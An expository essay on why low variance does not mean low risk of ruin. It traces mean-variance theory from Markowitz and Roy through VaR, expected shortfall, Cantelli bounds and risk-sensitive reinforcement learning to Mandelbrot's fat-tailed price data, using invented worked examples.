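# Why Low Variance Does Not Mean Low Risk of Catastrophe

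## What variance measures and how it came to stand for risk

Variance measures how widely outcomes scatter around their average. It became the standard measure of risk in finance in the second half of the twentieth century, and researchers who train artificial agents later borrowed it. Its appeal is that an investment whose value swings wildly is unpleasant to own. But a steady return can come with a small chance of a loss so large that the owner never recovers, in which case low variance is poor evidence of safety. The collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 and the failures of bank risk models in 2007 and 2008 showed that this mathematical problem also matters in practice.

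### Scatter, ruin and the tail

An investment's return is its total gain or loss over one period. Suppose a fund's annual return, as a percentage of its capital, can take one of four values.

| Return | Probability | Distance from the mean | Squared distance × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5% | 50% | +3 | 4.50 |
| +1% | 45% | −1 | 0.45 |
| −10% | 4% | −12 | 5.76 |
| −55% | 1% | −57 | 32.49 |

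The mean, or expected return, weights each outcome by its probability: 0.50 × 5 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.04 × 10 − 0.01 × 55 = 2 per cent. The variance is the average squared distance from that mean, here 43.2, the sum of the last column. Variance is in squared percentage points, which are awkward to use, so people usually quote its square root, the standard deviation or sigma, here about 6.6 percentage points. In finance, the standard deviation of returns is called volatility.

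Three quarters of this variance comes from the last row, so the bad year does affect the figure. But nobody can tell from 43.2 alone where the scatter came from. A second fund that either gains 8.6 per cent or loses 4.6 per cent each year, with equal probability, has the same mean and, up to rounding, the same variance, but its worst year brings only a small loss.

The two funds differ in their catastrophe exposure. Ruin means a loss past which the investor, firm or agent cannot continue or recover, and that threshold depends on the holder. Leverage, the ratio of the positions held to the holder's own capital, strongly affects how small a fall in the positions causes ruin. At a leverage of ten, a 5 per cent fall costs half the capital. Suppose that the fund in the table faces ruin at a loss of 50 per cent, because its lenders would then demand their money back. Its catastrophe exposure consists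 of the probability of a loss beyond that threshold, 1 per cent a year, and the size of such a loss, 55 per cent of capital. The coin-toss fund has no such exposure. A 1 per cent annual chance accumulates, so over twenty independent years the chance of at least one such loss is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent.

Statisticians say a distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are far more probable than under a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same variance. The fund in the table has a one in 100 chance of losing 50 per cent or more. Under a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, the chance would be about one in 800 trillion. The fund's tail is fat only in this loose sense, because it has just four possible outcomes and therefore a worst case. A tail that is fat in the strict sense has no worst case, and the chance of a loss above x is roughly proportional to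 x^−α when x is large, where α is called the tail exponent. A loss twice as large is eight times rarer when α = 3 but less than three times rarer when α = 1.5, so a smaller α means a fatter tail.

Two other measures use only the bad end of the list. Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that an investor has only a stated probability of exceeding over a stated period. Glasserman (1999), in *Value at Risk (A)*, called it the most important benchmark for portfolios of complex instruments. For the fund in the table, the 99 per cent one-year VaR is 10 per cent of capital, since only the last row is worse and that row has a probability of 1 per cent. It would still be 10 per cent if the last row were a loss of 95 instead of 55. Goldman Sachs acknowledged this limit in a 1996 research report that Glasserman quotes, describing its own daily VaR as a regularly occurring event and expressly not as a worst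 case.

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases. Machine-learning researchers call it conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For the worst 5 per cent of years it is (4 × 10 + 1 × 55) / 5 = 19 per cent, so it does reflect the size of the loss in the last row. But a fund that lost exactly 19 per cent in each of those bad years would have the same expected shortfall and would never reach the ruin threshold. Sarma, in *Comparing downside risk measures for heavy tailed distributions*, likewise cautions that expected shortfall may not always distinguish between assets with different risks.

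### Two papers of 1952

The practice of equating risk with variance goes back to a puzzle about diversification. An investor who cares only about expected return should put all his money into the security with the highest expected return. Real investors spread their money, and Markowitz, in *Portfolio Selection* (1952), thought this was sensible. He therefore rejected the rule of maximizing expected return alone, both as a description of what investors do and as advice to them.

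Earlier economists had relied on the law of large numbers to deal with risk. Under this law, the average of many independent outcomes comes close to the expected one. Rubinstein's *A History of the Theory of Investments* (2006) recounts that John Hicks used it in 1931 to argue that most risks would cancel out across a large group in a moderate time. Markowitz replied that the returns on securities are too closely correlated for that, and that "diversification cannot eliminate all variance."

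In place of the old rule he proposed that the investor treat expected return as desirable and variance of return as undesirable. A portfolio is efficient if no other offers a higher expected return without more variance, or a lower variance without less expected return. The investor then picks whichever efficient portfolio suits him. To find these portfolios one needs the variance of the whole, which depends on how its parts move together:

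σ_P² = Σⱼ xⱼ²σⱼ² + Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ xⱼxₖρⱼₖσⱼσₖ

xⱼ is the share of the money in security j, σⱼ is that security's standard deviation, and ρⱼₖ is the correlation between securities j and k. The product ρⱼₖσⱼσₖ is their covariance. Markowitz used the formula to explain that sixty railway securities make a poorly diversified portfolio because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. In an invented example, a portfolio holds sixty securities in equal amounts, each with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The portfolio's standard deviation is 14.3 per cent if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, but 6.8 per cent if the correlation is 0.1.

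Markowitz moved from variance to risk in only a few lines, observing that if financial writers replaced the word "risk" with "variance of return", "little change of apparent meaning would result". He was describing how people used the word, not arguing that variance captures the danger of ruin. He thought his mean-variance rule was more plausible for investment than for speculation, and he noted that a taste for gambling might depend on the third moment of returns, a measure of how lopsided they are.

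He soon had doubts about variance as well. In his 1959 book, Rubinstein reports, he recommended replacing it with semivariance because variance penalizes very high returns as much as very low ones. Semivariance averages the squared distances of the outcomes below a benchmark and leaves out those above it. With the mean as the benchmark, it is 38.7 for the fund in the table and 21.6 for the coin-toss fund, so it distinguishes them, but neither number is a probability of ruin.

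A. D. Roy, working independently, arrived at the same formula for portfolio variance in 1952 but started from disaster. According to Rubinstein, his investor names a disaster level d, a return below which he gives high priority to not falling, and chooses the portfolio with the largest value of

(μ − d) / σ

where μ is the expected return. Roy called the principle "safety first". Chiu, Wong and Li (2012), in *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, state its aim as minimising the probability of disaster, provided that expected final wealth is no lower than the disaster level. If returns are normal, the portfolio with the largest ratio is also the one with the smallest chance of ending below d. If they are not, the mean and variance yield only an upper limit on that chance, the Chebyshev bound, which made the criterion usable in practice,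 as Jansen (2000), in *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk*, explains.

Roy's criterion was designed to avoid disaster, but it still relied on the mean and the standard deviation. With the disaster level d at −50 per cent, the fund in the table and the coin-toss fund both score 52 / 6.6, or 7.9. Pav (2015), in *Safety Third*, adapted the criterion to returns that are not normal and found that an investor who follows it does not always prefer positive skew (a long tail of gains). The preference depends on the length of the investment, the expected return and the disaster level.

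Rubinstein credits Roy as the first researcher writing in English to stress that investors care differently about the upside and the downside. Markowitz wrote in 1999 that Roy could claim "an equal share of this honor" for fathering portfolio theory. Roy published only one paper on the subject, and the theory became associated with Markowitz.

### Why variance was convenient

Variance is attractive partly because the variance of a sum of independent bets is the sum of their variances. Values at risk and probabilities of ruin do not add up so simply. If an investor divides his capital equally among four independent copies of the fund in the table, the variance of his return falls from 43.2 to 10.8 and the standard deviation halves to 3.3 per cent.

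When the bets are related, calculating their combined variance requires only one more thing, the covariance matrix, which is a table of each security's variance and each pair's covariance. For 100 securities it holds 100 variances and 4,950 distinct covariances, far fewer numbers than a full description of how 100 returns behave jointly would need. All of them can be estimated from past prices. Markowitz suggested using past values as a tentative starting point, to which practical men should then apply their judgement. Because a covariance averages over ordinary and extreme days alike, it can miss tail dependence, the tendency of several securities to suffer extreme losses together.

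Variance looks like an even better measure of risk if returns are normally distributed, because the mean and standard deviation then determine the probability of every outcome. RiskMetrics, which J.P. Morgan released free on the web in 1995, relied on this. According to Glasserman, it treated all asset returns as normal, estimated a portfolio's standard deviation from historical data and multiplied it by a constant, 1.65 for a 95 per cent VaR. He thought assuming normality was tolerable for stocks and currencies but "altogether unpalatable" for options, whose returns are often highly skewed. J.P. Morgan had excluded portfolios with options from the start.

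The fund in the table shows how such a method can seem reliable when it is not. A point 1.65 standard deviations below the mean is a loss of 8.8 per cent. The chance of a greater loss is 4 + 1 = 5 per cent, which matches the normal distribution. A test of the method at the 95 per cent level would therefore find nothing wrong, even though the same bell curve understates the chance of ruin by a factor of about eight trillion.

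The financial industry took more than twenty years to adopt these ideas, according to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts. The institute quotes the view that it took the stock market losses of the early 1970s and ERISA, the American pension law of 1974, to bring about the change. Academics meanwhile disputed whether mean and variance were enough. Many preferred expected utility, which assigns a value to each possible outcome and averages those values. Markowitz (1976) answered in *Markowitz Revisited* that mean and variance can come close to expected utility, and that the simpler method is then good enough. How close they come depends on the possible outcomes, and the match may be poor when one of them would end the investor's career.

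There was also no agreement that "more variable" means "higher variance". In *Increasing Risk*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) found at least four plausible and apparently different ways to define when one random quantity is more variable than another. Mean-variance analysis has nonetheless stayed at the centre of portfolio theory, though Palomar (2024) writes in *Portfolio Optimization* that most practitioners combine the plain version with rules of thumb or avoid it altogether.

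### The formula and its move to learning agents

The mean-variance criterion, in its compact form, is to choose whatever maximises

E[R] − βVar(R)

where R is the return, E[R] its expected value, and β a coefficient that sets how much expected return one would give up to reduce the variance. The 1952 paper describes the whole set of efficient portfolios and leaves the choice to the investor; fixing β makes that choice for him. With β = 0.01 the fund in the table scores 2 − 0.43 = 1.57 and beats a certain return of 1 per cent. With β = 0.03 it scores 0.70 and loses to it. The coin-toss fund gets the same score as the fund in the table whatever the value of β.

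Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error, adopted the criterion almost unchanged. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return R is now the total reward over it. The usual goal is to maximise the expected return, which Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, call risk-neutral. They recommend penalising variability when a policy will run only a few times, and treat the need to avoid bad states entirely in hazardous settings as a separate matter.

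Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, developed learning algorithms for several criteria that involve variance. These include the highest expected return with variance kept under a cap, and the Sharpe ratio, which divides expected return by standard deviation. They measured the variance of the whole episode's return because the variability of rewards from one step to the next would miss how an episode unfolds. They chose variance because practitioners already used such criteria and people seem to understand it well, not because it made computation easier. They point out that standard dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by working through its stages, fails on these criteria, as Matthew Sobel had recognised in 1982. Their algorithms find local optima, which are policies that no small adjustment can improve.

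### Two different objections

Two objections to variance as a measure of risk are easily confused. One applies even when the variance is finite and known exactly. More data would not improve on the figure of 43.2 for the fund in the table, for example, yet the fund still has a 1 per cent chance of ruin each year. The remedy is a better summary of the same outcomes. Expected shortfall in the worst 1 per cent of years, for instance, is 55 per cent for this fund and 4.6 per cent for the coin-toss fund.

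The other objection is that a measured variance may not estimate anything stable. If the tail exponent is 2 or less, the variance is infinite. A variance can still be calculated from any finite record, but it never settles as the record grows. It drifts down through quiet stretches and jumps at the next extreme loss. With an exponent between 2 and 4, the variance is finite, but estimates of it converge slowly and erratically. Even without fat tails, the variance may change over time, so last year's figure may no longer describe the current market. Switching to expected shortfall helps much less here, because estimates of it from a record depend on the few extreme losses that the record happens to contain.

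## How a low variance can contain a ruinous loss

An invented example shows that a variance penalty can favour a dangerous policy even when every probability is known exactly. An agent must choose one of two policies and run it many times, with each run independent. Under policy A, the return is normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. Policy B is usually steadier, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, but in one run out of 10,000 an accident lowers the return by 200. A return below −100 counts as ruin.

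### Two policies

The accident lowers B's mean by 0.0001 × 200 = 0.02. It adds 0.0001 × 0.9999 × 200² ≈ 4 to B's variance, which would otherwise be 1.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 9.98 |
| Variance | 9 | 5.00 |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 9.10 | 9.48 |
| Chance of ruin in one run | about 10⁻²⁹⁴ | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of ruin within 10,000 runs | about 10⁻²⁹⁰ | 63% |

With β = 0.1, B is the better choice under the mean-variance criterion. Yet an accident under B leads to a return of about −190, far past the ruin threshold. A's return would have to fall almost 37 standard deviations below its mean to get there.

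The chance of completing 10,000 runs of B without ruin is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, which leaves the 63 per cent chance of ruin. The chance of ruin passes one half after roughly 6,930 runs. B's score describes a single run, so it stays the same however many times the agent will repeat B.

The variance penalty is also the only reason to choose B. An agent with β = 0 would compare only the means, 10 and 9.98, and choose A. Once β exceeds 0.005, the agent chooses B, because the penalty on A's extra variance of 4 outweighs the 0.02 difference in the means. Raising β further strengthens the agent's preference for B, the policy that can end in ruin. At β = 1, A scores 1 and B scores 4.98.

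### How calm runs pay for a disaster

The same thing can happen whenever a rare loss comes on top of ordinary scatter. Let the ordinary variance be s², and let a loss of size L occur independently with probability p. Then

Var(R) = s² + p(1 − p)L² ≈ s² + pL²

when p is small. The expected return falls by pL. Squaring the loss does make large losses count for more, since doubling L quadruples its contribution to the variance. But p multiplies the square, and a sufficiently small p can cancel a loss of any size.

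A's variance is 9 and B's ordinary runs contribute only 1, so accidents could add another 8 before B's variance matched A's. If each accident loses 200, B could have one as often as once in 5,000 runs. The mean-variance criterion is slightly stricter because it also counts the expected loss, but with β = 0.1 it would still rank B above A if accidents were rarer than about one in 5,250 runs.

The budget also does not determine how rare or how large the accident is. The three versions of B below all have the same ordinary runs.

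| Loss | Probability per run | Added variance | Mean | Score at β = 0.1 | Return after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 100 | about 4 | 9.80 | 9.30 | about −10 |
| 200 | 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9.98 | 9.48 | about −190 |
| 2,000 | 1 in a million | about 4 | 9.998 | 9.50 | about −1,990 |

The score rises as the accident gets worse, because the added variance stays the same while the expected loss, pL, falls from 0.2 to 0.002. The first version has the lowest score of the three, although it practically never leads to ruin. It is less clear whether the third version is safer than the second. The third brings ruin a hundred times less often, so an agent that will run only 10,000 times faces a 1 per cent chance of ruin instead of 63 per cent. But its loss is ten times as large, which matters if someone other than the agent has to bear the loss beyond the threshold.

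A seller of disaster insurance, for example, collects steady premiums in most years and occasionally pays out far more than he has ever collected. His income in ordinary years may vary much less than a shopkeeper's.

### The most danger a variance cap allows

Suppose one knows only that the variance of the return is at most v. How likely can a fall of L or more below the mean be? Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided relative of Chebyshev's, gives the answer:

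P(R ≤ E[R] − L) ≤ v / (v + L²)

To prove it, let Y = E[R] − R be the shortfall below the mean. Y has a mean of zero and a variance of at most v. Take any number u ≥ 0. Whenever Y is at least L, (Y + u)² is at least (L + u)². A quantity that is never negative can reach a given level with a probability no greater than its average divided by that level, so

P(Y ≥ L) ≤ E[(Y + u)²] / (L + u)² ≤ (v + u²) / (L + u)²

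This holds for every u, and the right-hand side is smallest at u = v/L, where it equals v/(v + L²).

No better bound is possible from the mean and variance alone. Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, show that exactly one distribution reaches the bound. It has two outcomes, a fall of L below the mean with probability v/(v + L²) and a return v/L above the mean otherwise. If the mean is 10 and the variance is 5, ruin (a return of −100) requires a fall of 110, and the bound is 5/(5 + 110²), or 1 in 2,421. The distribution with this maximum probability of ruin returns the same amount, about 10.05, in 2,420 runs out of 2,421 and −100 in the other.

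B's chance of ruin is 1 in 10,000, which is within its bound. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would put that chance below 1 in 10⁵²⁷. A is almost perfectly safe, yet its bound is 1 in 1,345, which is looser than B's.

Ion and colleagues also give bounds for distributions with a single peak, and for those that are also symmetric. The table applies these bounds to falls of 3, 5 and 10 standard deviations, to show how far a little knowledge of the distribution's shape closes the gap between Cantelli's figure and the normal one.

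| Fall below the mean | Any distribution | Single peak | Single peak and symmetric | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | at most 10% | at most 4.4% | at most 2.5% | 1 in 740 |
| 5 sigma | at most 3.8% | at most 1.7% | at most 0.9% | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 10 sigma | at most 0.99% | at most 0.44% | at most 0.22% | 1 in 10²³ |

If the distribution has no second hump like B's around −190, the bound falls by a factor of 9/4. If it is also symmetric, the bound roughly halves again. All three bounds still shrink only with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts each one to about a quarter. Under the normal distribution, the probability falls much faster, roughly like e^(−k²/2) at k standard deviations.

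The same inequality can be rearranged to give the worst-case value at risk, which *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) derives for any given mean and variance. At the 99 per cent level, it is 9.95 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution. *Assessing Financial Model Risk* (2013) puts the ratio of the worst-case figure to the normal one broadly between 3 and 4 for the probabilities commonly used in finance. A bank could cover that with a safety multiplier, but at a probability of 1 in 10,000 the ratio is 27, and it keeps growing as the event becomes rarer, so no fixed multiplier protects against the rarest losses.

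Knowing the fourth moment helps more. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. Knowing that the kurtosis is at most 3 lowers the worst-case 99 per cent figure from 9.95 to 3.88 standard deviations, according to *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis* (2026). B's kurtosis is about 6,400, which would alarm anyone who knew it. But nearly all of it comes from the accident, so a record without an accident would not reveal it.

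One could object that these worst cases are contrived. Savage (1961) notes in *Probability Inequalities of the Tchebycheff Type* that most such inequalities cannot be improved, because some exceptional distribution attains them. He also notes that Chebyshev's inequality gives a very poor estimate of the probability of large deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. A better bound may exist if one can rule out the exceptional distributions.

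Experiments with learning agents suggest that the true chance of an extreme loss can be much closer to the worst case than to a normal distribution's prediction. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) trained agents with the requirement that no more than 2 per cent of runs exceed a cost limit. To enforce this, the method kept Cantelli's bound, computed from the mean and variance of the cost, under 2 per cent as far as training allowed. In one task a simulated ant-like robot had to run forward on a limited battery, and in another a robot had to reach a target without entering hazardous areas. By the end of training, the limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost in the first task and 5.0 in the second. The share of runs that exceeded it was 0.2 per cent in the first and 1.1 per cent in the second. Cantelli's bound at those distances is 2.6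 and 3.8 per cent, which is about 13 times the actual rate in the first task and between 3 and 4 times in the second. A normal distribution would underestimate the rate by a factor of two million in the first task and 30,000 in the second.

A tight enough cap on variance can therefore guarantee safety. With a mean of 10, holding the chance of ruin to one in a million would require a variance of no more than 0.0121, or a standard deviation of no more than 0.11. That cap would exclude A as well as B. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge this drawback in their own constraint, which can reject policies that earn more and still respect the limit on excessive costs.

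### Safety first and the wrong policy

Roy's safety-first criterion relies on an upper limit of this kind. By Chebyshev's inequality, if d is the disaster level, the chance of landing at least μ − d away from the mean, in either direction, is no more than

σ² / (μ − d)²

Minimizing this fraction maximizes Roy's ratio, (μ − d)/σ. Browne notes in *The Risks and Rewards of Minimizing Shortfall Probability* that the resulting criterion is closely related to Markowitz's mean-variance framework. Cantelli's sharper inequality would lead to the same choices, because its limit, 1/(1 + k²), is also smallest when Roy's ratio, k, is largest.

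With the disaster level at −100, Roy's ratio is 110/3 = 36.7 for A and 109.98/2.24 = 49.2 for B, so an investor who follows a rule designed to avoid disaster also picks B. B does have the lower upper limit on the chance of disaster, but that limit is close to the true chance only for some distributions. When one policy is normal and the other is close to the worst case, comparing their limits is a poor way to judge which is more likely to end in disaster.

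### What the mean-variance criterion leaves out

Expected utility gives another view of the same failure. Suppose the agent has exponential utility, so that it values a return R at −e^(−aR), where a > 0 is its risk aversion. Its certainty equivalent is the sure return that it would consider exactly as good as the gamble:

CE = −(1/a) ln E[e^(−aR)]

Expanding this in powers of a gives

CE = E[R] − (a/2)Var(R) + (a²/6)κ₃ − (a³/24)κ₄ + …

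The first two terms are the mean-variance criterion with β = a/2, so a risk aversion of 0.2 corresponds to the β of 0.1 in the example. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) gives the same expansion with the opposite sign convention, so negative values of its parameter mean risk aversion. The third term contains κ₃, the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative when the long tail is on the side of losses. The fourth contains κ₄, the average fourth power of the deviation minus three times the squared variance.

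For a normal return, κ₃, κ₄ and everything after them are zero. The criterion is then exact, and A's certainty equivalent is 9.1, the same as its score. For B one can calculate the expectation directly:

E[e^(−0.2R)] = e^(−2 + 0.02) × (0.9999 + 0.0001 × e^40)

Since e^40 is about 2.4 × 10¹⁷, the accident dominates the sum despite its tiny probability. The logarithm of the sum is 28.8, and dividing by −0.2 gives a certainty equivalent of about −144. The agent would therefore rather accept a sure loss of 143 than run B once, even though B scores 9.48 on the criterion meant to approximate the agent's preferences.

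The missing terms account for the difference. For B, the variance term subtracts 0.5, the third-order term 5.3 and the fourth-order term 53. Later terms keep growing, and the series does not converge for B once the risk aversion exceeds about 0.05. Such an expansion works when a times the size of the deviations is small. That product is about 0.2 for B's ordinary runs but 40 for the accident.

The disagreement does not require preferences as extreme as those behind −144, which give up so much to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 200. At a much milder risk aversion of 0.02, the certainty equivalents are 9.91 for A and 9.72 for B, while the criterion with β = 0.01 gives 9.91 and 9.93 and still favours B. The agent with exponential utility prefers A at every risk aversion from zero up to almost 50.

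The criterion also penalises gains as much as losses, the flaw that led Markowitz to recommend semivariance. Suppose policy C has the same ordinary runs as B, but once in 10,000 runs it brings a windfall of 200 instead of an accident. C scores 9.52 and B scores 9.48, and even that small difference comes from their means. The exact certainty equivalents are 9.90 for C and −144 for B. Removing the windfall from C raises its score from 9.52 to 9.90, so an agent that follows the criterion would give up some reward to avoid a windfall. *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013) examines a conflict of this kind known as the Borch paradox.

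García and Fernández list this equal treatment of gains and losses among the limits of variance as a measure of risk, along with its neglect of unlikely but severe events. They also warn against using methods based on exponential utility where a policy with a small variance can carry a large risk, because these methods associate risk with variance. The example supports this warning only for the two-term approximation. The exact exponential criterion is extremely sensitive to B's accident, and if anything, its weakness is that one remote event can determine the whole result.

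### When variance ranks the dangers correctly

B's true variance does reflect the accident, which accounts for four fifths of it. If the accident caused a loss of 300 instead of 200, B's variance would be 10, more than A's, and the criterion would favour A at any β. With a loss of 200, B's variance of 5 looks better than A's 9, even though B's comes mostly from a disaster and A's comes from harmless scatter.

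That trouble disappears if all the options have the same shape. Elliptical distributions are the standard case. Returns on a set of securities are jointly elliptical if one can generate them by choosing a direction uniformly at random, choosing a distance independently of the direction, and then applying a fixed linear stretch and a fixed shift to the resulting point. In symbols, the list of returns is

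X = m + ρSU

where U is a random point on the unit sphere, ρ is the random distance, S is a fixed matrix and m is a fixed list of means. Curves of equal probability density, where a density exists, are ellipses in two dimensions, hence the name.

Any portfolio of such securities has a return of the same shape as any other, moved along by its mean and widened or narrowed by its standard deviation. If F is the distribution of the return after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the chance of a return below d is

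P(R < d) = F(−(μ − d)/σ)

and F is the same for every portfolio. Roy's ratio then orders portfolios correctly by their chance of disaster. Among portfolios with the same mean, the one with the lowest variance has the smallest chance of falling below any level under that mean. Its value at risk and expected shortfall are also the lowest, because for each of them the distance below the mean is a fixed multiple of σ.

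Some distributions with fat tails are elliptical, like the normal distribution. One is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a tail exponent of 3 and a finite variance. (If the variance is infinite, the argument needs another measure of width.) If A has this distribution instead of the normal, with the same mean and standard deviation, its chance of ruin is about 1 in 230,000. Reducing the standard deviation from 3 to 1 lowers that chance to about 1 in 6.3 million. The policy with the lower variance is therefore safer here, but the variance alone does not give the probability of ruin, which also depends on F.

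Fat tails alone therefore do not make variance a misleading way to rank choices. Variance misleads in the two-policy example because the distributions for A and B have different shapes. Share options and insurance contracts change the shape of a portfolio's return distribution as well as its spread. An agent that learns to avoid frequent small losses by accepting a rare large one does the same to its own distribution of returns.

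### Markowitz's defence

Markowitz (2014) argued in *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility* that mean-variance analysis does not require returns to be normal or utility to be quadratic. Critics often say it does, but he replied that they were confusing sufficient conditions with necessary ones. He thought the proper test was whether a careful choice from the efficient portfolios comes close to maximising expected utility for a wide variety of risk-averse investors.

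The argument again uses a Taylor expansion. Markowitz (2012), in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*, recommends approximating the expected utility of a return with mean E and variance V by

U(E) + ½U″(E)V

where U″ is the second derivative of the utility function, which is negative for an investor who dislikes risk. This works if returns are not "too spread out". Haim Levy and Markowitz tested the idea in 1979 on the annual returns of 149 investment companies. For each of several utility functions, they computed the average utility of each company's returns and compared it with the mean-variance approximation. The correlation across companies was 0.997 for logarithmic utility and at least that high for nearly all the others.

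The approximation worked less well when returns varied more. For the annual returns of 97 individual stocks, the correlation for logarithmic utility was 0.880. It was 0.995 for monthly returns, which are less spread out, and 0.998 for annual returns on small portfolios of five or six stocks. Markowitz also cites a 1994 study by Walter Hlawitschka that found the approximation worked well for portfolios of ten call options each.

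The exceptions were the most risk-averse of the exponential investors, whose utility was −e^(−b(1 + R)), with the return R expressed as a fraction of capital. The correlation fell to 0.949 at b = 3, 0.855 at b = 5 and 0.447 at b = 10. Levy and Markowitz called the investor with b = 10 pathologically risk averse. He would prefer a sure gain of 10 per cent to an even chance of nothing or a gain of a billion per cent. His indifference to enormous gains is odd, but it does not show that caring a great deal about large losses is unreasonable, and the approximation broke down for investors who do.

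*A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice* (Whelan, 2026) defends the same position with a different argument. Whelan expands utility around the wealth an investor would have without taking risk and derives a portfolio proportional to Markowitz's, without assuming normal returns or quadratic utility. He also derives the best portfolio with the third-order term included, and in his empirical tests its composition is essentially the same. In the two-policy example, that term would reverse the choice at a risk aversion of either 0.02 or 0.2. Whelan's finding therefore depends on the assets, and it carries over to other options only if their returns are about as lopsided as those he tested.

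Markowitz himself cites 1986 work by Robert Grauer showing that the approximation may do poorly for highly leveraged portfolios. We can see why by comparing the fund that has a 1 per cent chance of losing 55 per cent with the coin-toss fund that has the same mean and variance. Suppose an investor has logarithmic utility, meaning that he cares about the long-run growth rate of his wealth. Without leverage, the approximation gives both funds an expected logarithm of 0.0177, or growth of about 1.8 per cent a year. The exact figures are 0.0167 for the fund with the rare loss and 0.0177 for the coin-toss fund. So far Markowitz is right, and the investor loses little by looking only at the mean and the variance.

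Suppose he now borrows, at no interest, until his positions are 1.8 times his capital. The rare loss becomes 99 per cent of his capital. The approximation now gives 0.029 for both funds. That is still correct for the coin-toss fund, but the exact figure for the other is −0.003, so an investor who held it year after year would lose wealth in the long run. With slightly more leverage, the rare loss would wipe out his capital and the expected logarithm would be minus infinity, but the approximation would still be finite and positive.

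Markowitz knew that the logarithm behaves this way near a total loss, but he counted it in his method's favour that some mean-variance approximations had done well on the German and Japanese stock markets of the twentieth century, which had extreme falls. This is good evidence for the method when holdings are diversified and unleveraged. It is weaker evidence when the investor uses leverage, because a fall that an ordinary shareholder survives can wipe out a leveraged one.

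He also challenged advocates of other risk measures, such as expected shortfall, to show that their measures approximate expected utility better than variance does, or to explain why they reject expected utility. The challenge is fair for investors whose utility changes smoothly over the possible outcomes. But if ruin ends everything for Roy's investor, his utility drops sharply at the disaster level, and a curve fitted around the average return does not show where the drop is or how large it is.

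## Mandelbrot's case against the normal distribution of prices

Every example so far has a variance that can be calculated exactly. In 1963 the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot argued that changes in some market prices have no finite variance, because very large changes happen too often. Researchers in finance soon set that claim aside, and later data mostly support them. But those data contain far more extreme changes than a normal distribution would produce, as Mandelbrot also argued.

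### Bachelier's model and four awkward facts

Mandelbrot attacked a model that dates from 1900, when Louis Bachelier described prices as a random walk. Bachelier assumed that the change in the price of a stock or commodity over a period of length T is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a variance proportional to T, and that changes over separate periods are independent. The standard deviation over T days is then √T times the standard deviation over one day. Later authors applied the same assumptions to the logarithm of the price, so that a typical change is proportional to the price.

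Economists had known for decades that real price changes do not fit this model well. Mandelbrot (1963), in *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices*, credits Wesley Mitchell with noticing in 1915 that their distribution is too peaked for a bell curve, with too many tiny changes and too many huge ones. In a 1962 abstract for *The variation of certain speculative prices*, Mandelbrot listed four facts that contradict Bachelier:

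1. Large price changes are much more frequent than a normal distribution implies.
2. Large changes often happen almost instantaneously.
3. Successive changes do not look independent. Price charts are full of recognisable patterns, on which technical analysts base their trading.
4. Price records do not look stationary, meaning that their statistical properties seem to shift. The variance of one stretch of prices can be very different from that of another.

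The shifting variance of price changes seemed to rule out any single statistical model. Mandelbrot kept Bachelier's assumption that the changes are independent but replaced the normal distribution with one whose variance is infinite. Under this model, huge changes and sudden jumps are ordinary events. The measured variance varies widely from sample to sample even if the market has not changed, and striking patterns arise by chance often enough to be believable.

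### The evidence from cotton

Mandelbrot began studying prices by accident. In 1961, while researching the distribution of incomes, he visited the Harvard economist Hendrik Houthakker and noticed that a diagram on Houthakker's blackboard was almost identical to one of his own. It showed changes in the price of cotton, which Houthakker had given up trying to model.

Mandelbrot collected three records: daily closing prices in New York for 1900–1905, a daily index of American prices for 1944–1958, and the New York price on the 15th of each month for 1880–1940. For each record he worked out what share of the changes exceeded a given size u, and plotted the logarithm of that share against the logarithm of u. If the tail follows a power law, the share is about Cu^−α for some constant C, and

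log(share) = log C − α log u

so the plot approaches a straight line with a slope of −α. A normal distribution would produce a curve that bends downwards ever more steeply.

Mandelbrot plotted rises and falls separately, which gave six curves, and compared them with a theoretical distribution that has α = 1.7. Each curve could be slid sideways to lie almost on top of the theoretical one. On a logarithmic scale, sliding a curve sideways means multiplying every change by the same number, so daily and monthly changes differed in scale but had nearly the same shape. The only misfit he saw at first, in the daily falls for 1944–1958, was slight, and it made those falls even less like a normal distribution than the theoretical curve was. Large falls were also somewhat more common than large rises.

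He also tracked the average squared daily change from a starting date in 1900, updating it with each day's price. If the variance is finite, this running average should eventually settle, but it had not after about 1,300 days. This evidence is weaker than the tail plots, because the average can take a very long time to settle when the variance is finite but the tail is fat, and because a variance that changes from year to year would produce much the same pattern.

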